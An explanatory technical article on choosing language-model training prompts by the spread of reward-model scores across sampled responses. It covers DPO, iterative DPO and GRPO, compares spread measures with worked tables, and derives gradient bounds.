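# Selecting language-model prompts by the spread of reward across sampled responses

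## What does it mean to select prompts by the spread of reward?

Prompt selection by reward spread is a way of choosing training data for a language model. A developer starts with a pool of prompts, such as questions and instructions from users, and samples several responses to each one from the model. A second model scores every response. The reward spread of a prompt is the difference between its highest and lowest scores, and the developer uses it to decide which prompts to keep for labelling or training. Developers use this method late in building a chat model, when the model already writes fluent text and they are teaching it which responses people prefer.

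Researchers disagree about which prompts to keep. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts with the widest spread of reward and trained better models than they did with randomly chosen prompts. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed prompts with a wide reward gap between the best and worst responses, along with prompts whose worst response was poor or short, and trained better models than they did with the unfiltered pool.

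### From comparisons to scores

Researchers in this field call the language model a policy. For any prompt $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. Two responses sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely they vary.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, meant to predict how much people would like the response. Developers usually train it on comparisons. Labellers look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, or, in the version that Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, they rank four to nine responses and the developers break the ranking up into pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects these choices to scores:

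$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers the first response, and $r$ is the reward. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and four points 98%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices the labellers made.

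The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change any prediction, so the absolute level of a score carries little information from the labels. The reward model learned the differences between responses to the same prompt from people, and reward spread depends only on those differences.

### Direct preference optimization

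The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected score. A penalty holds the policy near a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now usually abbreviated to DPO. The penalised problem has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

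$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one response from that of another, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs nothing more than that subtraction. The result is a loss that a developer can compute from a preference pair, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

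$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. The quantity $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, the score that the policy itself assigns to a response. It is positive when training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy.

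Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step depends on a weight, which is the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the difference in implicit reward, rejected minus chosen. If training starts from the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero at first and every pair has a weight of one half. The weight falls to 0.12 when the chosen response's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.88 when it is two points lower. Pairs therefore have less influence on training as the policy learns to order them correctly.

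The loss does not use how far apart the external reward model scored the two responses. A pair with a gap of 0.1 points and a pair with a gap of 5 both enter it only as one chosen and one rejected text. If wide-gap pairs train a policy better or worse than narrow-gap pairs, the cause must be the texts themselves or how often the label is right.

### One round of iterative DPO

In offline DPO the pairs come from a fixed dataset. Iterative DPO makes new pairs from the current policy in repeated rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) sets out a complete recipe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and one round goes like this:

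1. Draw a batch of prompts (20,000 per round in this recipe).
2. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7.
3. Score all eight with the reward model and rank them.
4. Take the top response as chosen and the bottom one as rejected. If the two texts are the same, drop the pair.
5. Train with DPO on the pairs collected so far, keeping the original model as the reference, and start the next round with the new policy.

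Three rounds raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark described below, from 10.2% to 31.3%, while ordinary DPO reached 22.5%. Pairing the best response with the worst is common. For example, the algorithm in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also pairs the highest-reward and lowest-reward responses out of eight.

All this sampling and scoring takes a lot of compute. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) matched the performance of iterative DPO with an offline method that skips the repeated generation, cutting training time by about 42%. They traced part of iterative DPO's advantage to its separate reward model, also used to select prompts by spread, which judged new responses more accurately than the implicit reward did.

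The developer can select prompts between steps 3 and 4, when every prompt has several scores. The developer reduces each prompt's scores to one number, such as their variance or the difference between the highest and lowest, and then keeps a fixed share of the prompts or applies a cut-off. Guo and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and kept the half of the prompts with the highest spread. Yu and colleagues sampled 64 in their main experiments and tuned cut-offs. The rule in step 4 about identical texts is also a crude form of this selection, because a prompt whose best and worst responses are identical has no spread.

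### Choosing prompts and choosing pairs

Suppose a developer has two prompts, with four scored responses to each.

| Prompt | Reward scores | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Write a speech for my brother's wedding. | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 4.0 |

In prompt selection, the developer chooses which row to keep. A developer who favours high spread keeps the wedding speech, and one who favours low spread keeps the question about Australia. Pair selection comes afterwards, when the developer chooses which two responses in a row to compare. The four responses to the wedding prompt make six possible pairs. The best and worst responses have a reward gap of 4.0, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people would agree with the label. The top two have a gap of 1.5 and a predicted agreement of 82%. For the Australia prompt,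 predicted agreement is at most 55% whichever pair the developer picks, so the label is close to a coin toss.

The two decisions are easy to confuse in practice. When each prompt's best response is paired with its worst, keeping high-spread prompts also fills the training set with pairs that have wide reward gaps. Guo and colleagues paired responses this way when they compared high-spread, random and low-spread prompts. Yu and colleagues also used this pairing in their main experiments, although they describe their method as filtering whole prompts. A change in the trained model could therefore come from the prompts, the size of the gaps, or both.

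Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) select both prompts and response pairs in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They first rank prompts by the policy's entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in its responses, and generate one pair of responses for each of the top prompts. They then keep the pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward. Each prompt has only one pair at that stage, so dropping a pair also drops its prompt.

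### Saving labels or improving training

Developers filter prompts for two purposes, and the savings are quite different.

The first purpose is to spend less on labels by ranking the prompts before any annotator sees them. For example, with a pool of 10,000 prompts and five responses each, the policy generates 50,000 responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer sends only the top 1,000 prompts to annotators, who make 1,000 comparisons instead of 10,000. This replaces human work with computation, which is worthwhile when annotators are experts and the reward model is small. Muldrew and colleagues designed their procedure for a limited labeling budget. In each cycle, they generate and rank pairs, request labels for only the top-ranked ones, and retrain, stopping when the budget runs out. Their experiments used GPT-4 in place of a human annotator.

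Ranking prompts is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, so the ranking can't depend on those labels. It has to use scores from an existing reward model or the policy's implicit reward. If those scores are inaccurate for the prompts being ranked, the labeling budget is spent on the wrong prompts.

The second purpose is to improve the training set, or shorten training, after every response has been scored. Yu and colleagues filter at this point. One of their two scorers was a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, which graded each response ten times. With 64 responses per prompt, that comes to 640 gradings before the filter can keep or discard the prompt. Such a filter can produce a better model and reduce computation in the DPO step, but it saves no labels.

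Some experiments test the first purpose under the conditions of the second. Guo and colleagues trained a model on the 10% of prompts with the highest spread in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and it outperformed a model trained on the whole dataset. The preference labels had existed for years, but the result is evidence that a developer could have bought only a tenth of them, provided that the ranking works as well on a new pool of prompts.

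### How researchers measure the result

Most experiments in this literature report results on one or more of three benchmarks, each of which uses a language model as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a judge also based on GPT-4 Turbo outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity with the baseline. The judge favours long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose. The paper's correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then sets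 the length difference to zero. With this correction, the same two requests give scores of 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate is usually the main figure reported.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A judge compares each answer with a strong baseline's answer on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 tasks from real conversations between users and chatbots. Its judge works through a checklist of five to ten questions written for each task, then either grades the answer from 1 to 10 or compares it with answers from three baseline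 models.

The choice of benchmark may favour one side of the dispute over spread. Li and colleagues picked the Arena-Hard prompts partly for specificity, meaning that a prompt leaves no ambiguity about what the user wants. Filtering vague prompts out of training would make the training set look more like this test. WildBench draws on WildChat, a collection of conversations that also supplied most of Yu and colleagues' training prompts, although WildBench's makers arranged to keep the test tasks out of the public data.

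### A strong signal or an unclear prompt

The argument for selecting prompts with a high spread of reward is that the policy can learn more from them. Guo and colleagues contrast the prompt "Are you an AI assistant?", to which a model gives nearly the same answer each time, with "How to hack a computer?", to which it may respond with anything from harmful instructions to a proper refusal. Training can act on the differences between responses to the hacking prompt. Annotating responses to the other prompt is largely a waste of time because they barely differ.

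Yu and colleagues argue that when a prompt is vague or contradicts itself, the model has to guess what the user meant. Some guesses are right and others are badly wrong, so the scores spread widely. They therefore treat a small gap between scores as a sign of a good prompt. Other work also favors a small spread. In *AIR* (2025), selecting instructions by low variance beat selecting them by quality tags from language models by 2.2 points on average. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues that better instructions improve the worst responses, which narrows the gap, and that pairs with a wide gap are so easy to tell apart that they soon produce very small updates in training. Guo and colleagues also base their argument on the size of updates, but they recommend the opposite.

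Errors in the reward model also cause spread. For example, two equally good answers can receive different scores because one is longer. *RLHF Workflow* reports an average correlation between reward and length of 0.19 for one reward model and 0.06 for another. These correlations are small but enough to widen the spread on some prompts.

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, call the existing findings contradictory. They tried to remove confounding factors by assuming a reward model that is always right. They found that pairs of responses with a wide reward gap trained better models, even when they added noise to the reward estimates. But they measured the gap within each pair, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the prompt.

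The same spread of scores can have different causes. Responses to the wedding speech prompt in the table scored from −1.0 to 3.0. Perhaps the policy writes good speeches on some attempts and dull ones on others, and DPO could teach it to write the good ones more often. Or perhaps the scores vary because the user said nothing about the brother, not even his name, and the reward model happened to score one set of invented details higher than another. People disagree about which explanation is more common among high-spread prompts, and whether a developer can tell them apart before paying for labels.

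## How is the spread measured, and do the measures rank prompts alike?

The common measures of reward spread mostly agree on which prompts have almost no spread. They can disagree on which prompts have the most.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the expected squared distance between a response's score and the average score for the prompt. They also write it in a second form, with $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy:

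$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

In the second form, variance is half the average squared difference between two responses.

Reward variance depends on the policy and the reward model as well as the prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can give high variance for one policy and low variance for another. A ranking of prompts made for one policy may therefore be wrong for another.

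Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, because it runs over every possible response. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper about training image generators, separates the quantity that selection should favour from the estimator that scores prompts by it. For variance, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and average $\bar r$, the usual estimator is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the estimate correct on average.

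### Three kinds of gap

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, describe eva, a system that picks promising prompts and has a language model rewrite them into new ones. They sample six responses per prompt and tried three gaps, where $r_{(2)}$ is the second-highest score:

- best minus worst: $\max_i r_i - \min_i r_i$
- best minus average: $\max_i r_i - \bar r$
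- best minus second-best: $\max_i r_i - r_{(2)}$

All three measures are stand-ins for regret, the amount by which the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible policy's. The best possible policy is unknown, so the measures use the best sampled response instead. Best minus average is the easiest to interpret, since it estimates how much the policy would gain by always answering as well as it did on its best attempt. Ye and colleagues use best minus worst for offline methods such as DPO and best minus average for online reinforcement learning, because these worked best in their experiments.

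### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula before measuring spread. For two responses drawn independently from the policy, let $p(y_i, y_j)$ be the predicted probability that the first is preferred. Preference variance is the variance of that probability:

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \operatorname{Var}_{y_i, y_j}\big[p(y_i,y_j)\big], \qquad p(y_i,y_j) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)$$

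In the formal definition of PVar, $r$ is the policy's own implicit reward. Data selection uses a fixed external reward model instead, because the implicit reward changes as the policy learns. Also, when training starts from the reference policy, all implicit rewards are initially zero, so the formal PVar is zero for every prompt and can't rank them.

The estimator averages over all ordered pairs of sampled responses:

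$$\widehat{\mathrm{PVar}}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

The mean is exactly one half because each pair appears in both orders, and the two probabilities add up to one. PVar therefore cannot exceed 0.25, because a probability is never more than 0.5 away from one half, and 0.5 squared is 0.25.

A prompt's PVar comes close to the maximum of 0.25 only if nearly every pair of responses has a clear winner. Suppose a policy either refuses a request or complies with it, and all responses of one kind score alike. Two independent draws differ in kind at most half of the time, so the prompt's PVar is at most 0.125, however far apart the two scores are. Five responses that score 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 give a PVar of 0.243. Guo and colleagues used five responses per prompt and found values from near 0 up to the maximum in two datasets, which suggests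 that their reward model often spread its scores over many points.

### Four prompts ranked three ways

Each of the four prompts below has four scored responses. The flat prompt has the same scores as the question about Australia in the earlier table.

| Prompt | Scores | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best | Variance | PVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
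| Split | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5.33 | 0.155 |
| Stepped | 5, 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.17 | 0.160 |
| Outlier | 10, 10, 10, −10 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 100 | 0.125 |

From widest to narrowest, the rankings are:

- best-worst gap: outlier, stepped, split, flat
- variance: outlier, split, stepped, flat
- PVar: stepped, split, outlier, flat

Each variance is the sum of the squared distances from the average, divided by 3, which is one less than the number of scores. In the split prompt, every score is 2 points from the average, so the squares add up to 16 and the variance is 16/3, or 5.33. In the stepped prompt, two scores are 2.5 points away and the other two equal the average, which gives 12.5/3, or 4.17. The stepped prompt has the wider gap but the smaller variance. In the outlier prompt, the average is 5. Three of the squared distances are 25 and the fourth is 225, which gives 300/3, or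 100.

For PVar, four responses make six distinct pairs, and a tied pair adds nothing.

- Flat: four pairs differ by 0.1 and add about 0.0006 each, and one pair differs by 0.2 and adds 0.0025. The average over six pairs is 0.0008.
- Split: four pairs differ by 4 points. The sigmoid of 4 is 0.982, which is 0.482 above one half, and its square is 0.232. The average is 4 × 0.232 / 6 = 0.155.
- Stepped: four pairs differ by 2.5 points and add 0.180 each, and one pair differs by 5 and adds 0.243. The average is 0.160.
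- Outlier: three pairs differ by 20 points and add 0.25 each, and the other three are ties. The average is 0.75 / 6 = 0.125.

The outlier prompt falls from first to third because the sigmoid saturates. Once one response is clearly better, a larger lead barely changes the predicted preference. A difference of 20 points adds only 8% more to PVar than a difference of 4 points, but 25 times as much to the reward variance. For differences well below one point, the sigmoid is almost a straight line and PVar is close to one eighth of the reward variance, so the two measures rank prompts with such small differences alike.

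Reward variance, like PVar, depends only on the differences between rewards. Guo and colleagues are therefore wrong to explain the distinction by saying that responses with "high but very similar rewards" would have low PVar but potentially high reward variance. Scores of 9.1, 9.0, 9.0 and 8.9 have a variance of 0.007, the same as the flat prompt. PVar is low and variance is high when nearly all responses tie and a rare one scores far lower. If one response in a hundred scores 100 points below the rest, the variance is 99 and PVar is only 0.005.

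It isn't clear which ranking a developer should prefer. PVar averages over all pairs of responses, while DPO often trains only on the pair made up of the best and worst responses. For the outlier prompt, that pair has the clearest label of any in the table. But three of the prompt's four responses are already equally good, so the policy may have little left to learn from it beyond avoiding an occasional failure.

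Ranking prompts by the gap between the best and second-best rewards gives yet another order. The gap is zero for both the split and the outlier prompts, because their top two responses tie, and the flat prompt ranks above both. This gap measures whether one response stands out at the top, regardless of how bad the others are.

The size of the scores can matter as well as their order. In eva, a prompt's chance of selection is proportional to its gap. If a developer drew one of these four prompts with probability proportional to its score, the outlier prompt would have a 68% chance of selection under the best-worst gap, 91% under variance and 28% under PVar.

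For six scores drawn from a bell curve, the range and the standard deviation have a correlation of about 0.97, so the best-worst gap and the variance would rank such prompts similarly. The correlation is weaker when scores are lopsided or clustered, like those of the outlier and split prompts. When Ye and colleagues compared the measures, selecting prompts by variance gave a win rate of 54.8% on Arena-Hard, while selecting by any of the three gaps gave 60.0% or 60.1%.

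### How many responses, and at what temperature

With five responses per prompt, all of these estimates are noisy. If the scores follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimated variance is 71% of the true variance. When one prompt has twice the true variance of another, estimates from five responses each put them in the wrong order 26% of the time. With 64 responses each, this happens less than 1% of the time. PVar has the same problem, because the ten pairwise differences all come from the same five scores and so aren't independent measurements.

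Noise also affects the top of a ranking most, so a developer who keeps the top 10% of prompts keeps some with truly wide spread and some that happened to produce one unusual response.

The best-worst gap has a further problem, because it grows with the number of responses. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled up to 400 responses per prompt and describe the scores for a prompt as roughly normal, with standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a number, not the sigmoid). For large $n$ they give the approximation

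$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i - \min_i r_i\big] \approx 2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$$

The formula overstates the gap for small samples. For a normal distribution, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations with five responses, 4.7 with 64 and 5.9 with 400. The expected values of the variance estimate and of PVar don't change with $n$.

This complicates the comparison between the two sides of the dispute, because the same prompt would have a gap about twice as wide with the 64 responses of Yu and colleagues as with the five of Guo and colleagues. Widening every gap by the same factor would not change the ranking, but rare failures would. Suppose a policy produces a broken response to some prompt once in 50 attempts. The chance of drawing at least one broken response is about 10% with five samples and 73% with 64. The gap therefore depends largely on whether the policy ever fails badly on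 the prompt when there are 64 samples, and more on how ordinary responses differ when there are five.

Temperature changes the spread too. The definitions assume responses drawn from the policy itself, which means a temperature of 1. Guo and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and Xiao and colleagues at 0.8. Lower temperatures make likely words even more likely. At zero, the policy gives the same response every time, so every measure is zero.

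Lowering the sampling temperature reduces the spread more for some prompts than for others. Suppose a response can start with one of two words, one leading to a good response and the other to a bad one, and the bad word has a probability of 10% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.7, that probability falls to about 4%, and the variance between good and bad responses falls by more than half. If the two words are equally likely, lowering the temperature doesn't change the variance.

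### The scale of the reward model

Reward models score responses on different scales. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the training objective determines the scale, which is otherwise arbitrary, and average score margins are not comparable between models. *RewardBench* (2024) recorded the scores that many models gave to the same data. Most models trained as classifiers did not produce scores close to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Models trained with DPO produced large negative scores because they summed log-probabilities over all the words in a response.

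Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. The gap grows by a factor of $c$. Neither change affects the order of the prompts, but a cut-off chosen for one reward model is meaningless for another with a different reward scale, so keeping a fixed share of the prompts is safer.

PVar is different because rescaling moves the scores into or out of the range where the sigmoid saturates. The table shows PVar for the same four prompts with all scores divided by 10 or multiplied by 100.

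| Prompt | Scores ÷ 10 | Original scores | Scores × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.208 |
| Split | 0.006 | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| Stepped | 0.005 | 0.160 | 0.208 |
| Outlier | 0.073 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

PVar ranks the prompts exactly as variance does when scores are small, but when scores are large the flat prompt ties for first place, because even a trivial difference then counts as a certain preference. PVar is meaningful only if a one-point lead corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Training on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula is meant to produce this correspondence, but if the reward model is overconfident, all its score differences will be too large.

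Normalizing the scores can help or harm, depending on the method. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores to between 0 and 1 over a whole dataset. This doesn't change how prompts rank by gap or variance. But no two scores can then differ by more than 1, so there is little saturation and PVar ranks prompts almost the same way as variance.

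*DARC* (2026), which chooses among responses to a single prompt, instead standardizes scores within each prompt so that it can combine several scorers. This is reasonable for its purpose, but it would make variance useless for selecting prompts, because every prompt would have the same variance. The flat and stepped prompts would become identical, because their scores have the same shape and differ only in size.

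### Whole-number scores and responses from other models

Some developers have a language model grade responses in whole numbers. In *AIR*, the judge graded responses from 0 to 9, and the most common differences between two responses were 0 and 1. On such a scale, the gap between the best and worst responses can take only ten values, so thousands of prompts tie, and a rule such as "keep the top half" has to break ties arbitrarily. Some prompts show no spread only because the judge gives slightly different responses the same grade.

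One remedy is to average the grades from 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability that the judge assigns to it, which gives a fractional score. *AIR* tried this for labelling preference pairs, and the trained models scored 1.4 points lower on average than with whole-number grades. That experiment doesn't show whether fractional scores would be better for ranking prompts.

The low-variance prompts that did best in *AIR* had a variance of at most 1.5, and the high-variance ones had more than 3. With fixed cut-offs like these, dividing the sum of squared deviations by $n$ instead of $n-1$ can change which group a prompt falls in. If four responses score 7 and one scores 3, dividing by four gives a variance of 3.2, which puts the prompt in the high-variance group, while dividing by five gives 2.56, which puts it in the middle group.

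Each of these variances was calculated from five responses by different language models, so it is a poor estimate of the policy's own spread. The average grades of the 17 models used ranged from 3.59 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to 7.13 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Suppose four models give responses graded 7 and Phi-3-mini gives one graded 3.59, its average. The variance is 2.3, which is above the low-variance cut-off even though the prompt is not unusual. Selecting for low variance therefore partly selects prompts that happened not to be given to a weak model. It also favours prompts that weak and strong models answer equally well, which is different from prompts that a single policy answers consistently.

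## Why would a prompt whose responses score alike teach little?

A policy learns from a prompt by making its better responses more likely and its worse ones less likely. If all the responses get the same score, there is no basis for favoring any of them. A short calculation makes this precise for reinforcement learning. The argument is weaker for DPO, and the published theorem doesn't cover DPO as people use it.

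### The gradient of one prompt

Let $V(x)$ be the policy's average reward over its responses to prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises $V(x)$ fastest, which is the gradient:

$$\nabla V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes response $y$ more likely. The formula averages these changes over all responses, weighting each by the response's score minus the average score, $V(x)$. Subtracting $V(x)$ doesn't change the result, because probabilities sum to one, so the policy can't make every response more likely at once.

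The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the size of an average of products:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_y\big[(r(x,y) - V(x))^2\big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\|\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\|^2\big]}$$

The first factor in the bound is the standard deviation of the reward, the square root of the reward variance. If it is zero, so is the gradient. The bound does not otherwise depend on the average score, so the gradient is zero whether ten responses with equal scores are all terrible or all perfect.

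When responses are graded right or wrong, as with math problems that have a known answer, each one scores 1 or 0. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$. This peaks at 0.25 when the policy is right half the time, and falls to 0.09 when it is right 10% or 90% of the time and to about 0.01 at 1% or 99%.

### GRPO and exact ties

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses, the advantage of response $i$ is

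$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

GRPO weights each response by its advantage. If all the scores are equal, the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual implementations and sets the advantage to zero, so the reward produces no update for that prompt. A penalty for drifting from the reference policy can still update the model.

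Dividing by the standard deviation matters a lot when scores are close but not equal. The table uses the two prompts from the first section and adds a third with identical scores.

| Prompt | Scores | Scores minus average | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 3.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 2.0, 0.5, −0.5, −2.0 | 1.37, 0.34, −0.34, −1.37 |
| Capital of Australia | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
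| Identical scores | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The gap between the best and worst scores is 20 times as wide for the wedding prompt as for the Australia prompt, but their largest advantages are about the same. So with a reward model that outputs fractional scores, GRPO can make large changes to the policy based on differences of a tenth of a point. The advantages are all zero only when every response to a prompt gets exactly the same score.

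Right-or-wrong rewards are simpler. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the update is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the correct responses and $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the average over the incorrect ones. The fraction in front is the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. The proof takes a few lines. Each correct response has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each incorrect one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaging over the group gives $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$ times the difference between the two directions, and $k(G-k)/G^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so one factor of $\sigma$ remains. The result covers the first update after sampling and leaves out the drift penalty.

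With eight responses, the fraction is 0.50 for an even split, 0.33 when one response is correct, and zero when all are correct or all are wrong. Without the division by $\sigma$, it would be $\sigma^2$, which is 0.25 for the even split and 0.11 for one correct response. Dividing therefore gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, and its GRPO variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this removal gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which may be valuable to learn from. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable success probability, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number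 of steps.

### Low spread and unlearned prompts

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of the gradient bound for language models:

$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\operatorname{STD}(x)^{2/3}$$

$L$ is the maximum response length, $\operatorname{STD}(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the policy's scores for the next word. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument gives a tighter bound, $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\gamma\,\operatorname{STD}(x)$, because the paper's rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation can't exceed 1. The paper also extends the result to PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tests whether small gradients cause problems in practice.

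One experiment used GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, and two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Ten responses per prompt were sampled before training. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many prompts had a low average and a standard deviation near zero. Before training, the model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its responses were equally bad.

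Reinforcement learning changed the average reward less on prompts whose responses initially scored alike. The correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 on NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about passages of text, and 0.46 on ToTTo, a dataset of tables to describe in one sentence. Training the same models on example answers instead, which is called supervised fine-tuning, gave correlations of 0.05 and 0.16, so the prompts were learnable even though reinforcement learning had trouble with them.

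A policy could also learn little from such a prompt because it never happens to sample a good response. To rule that out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the gradient exactly. They pretrained each classifier to spread its guesses over several labels per example, then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for the rest. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among the pretraining labels, so nearly every guess scored −1. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised fine-tuning did so quickly.

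On NarrativeQA, the training reward was 0.101 with default settings, and the usual remedies (a larger learning rate, a higher temperature or a bonus for varied output) didn't raise it. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand raised it to 0.537. Even a shortened round, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps, led to 96% of the reward that the full round gave.

This complicates the case for dropping low-spread prompts. A prompt can have no spread because the policy has mastered it or because the policy always fails. In the second case, the policy still has plenty to learn, and a few example answers may be enough to create spread. However, the experiments used small models and no rewards from human feedback.

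### Reward models that barely separate responses

In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues turned to reward models and to the speed of training. A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. They proved that it doesn't: when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

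$$\Big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus makes this minimum time ten times longer.

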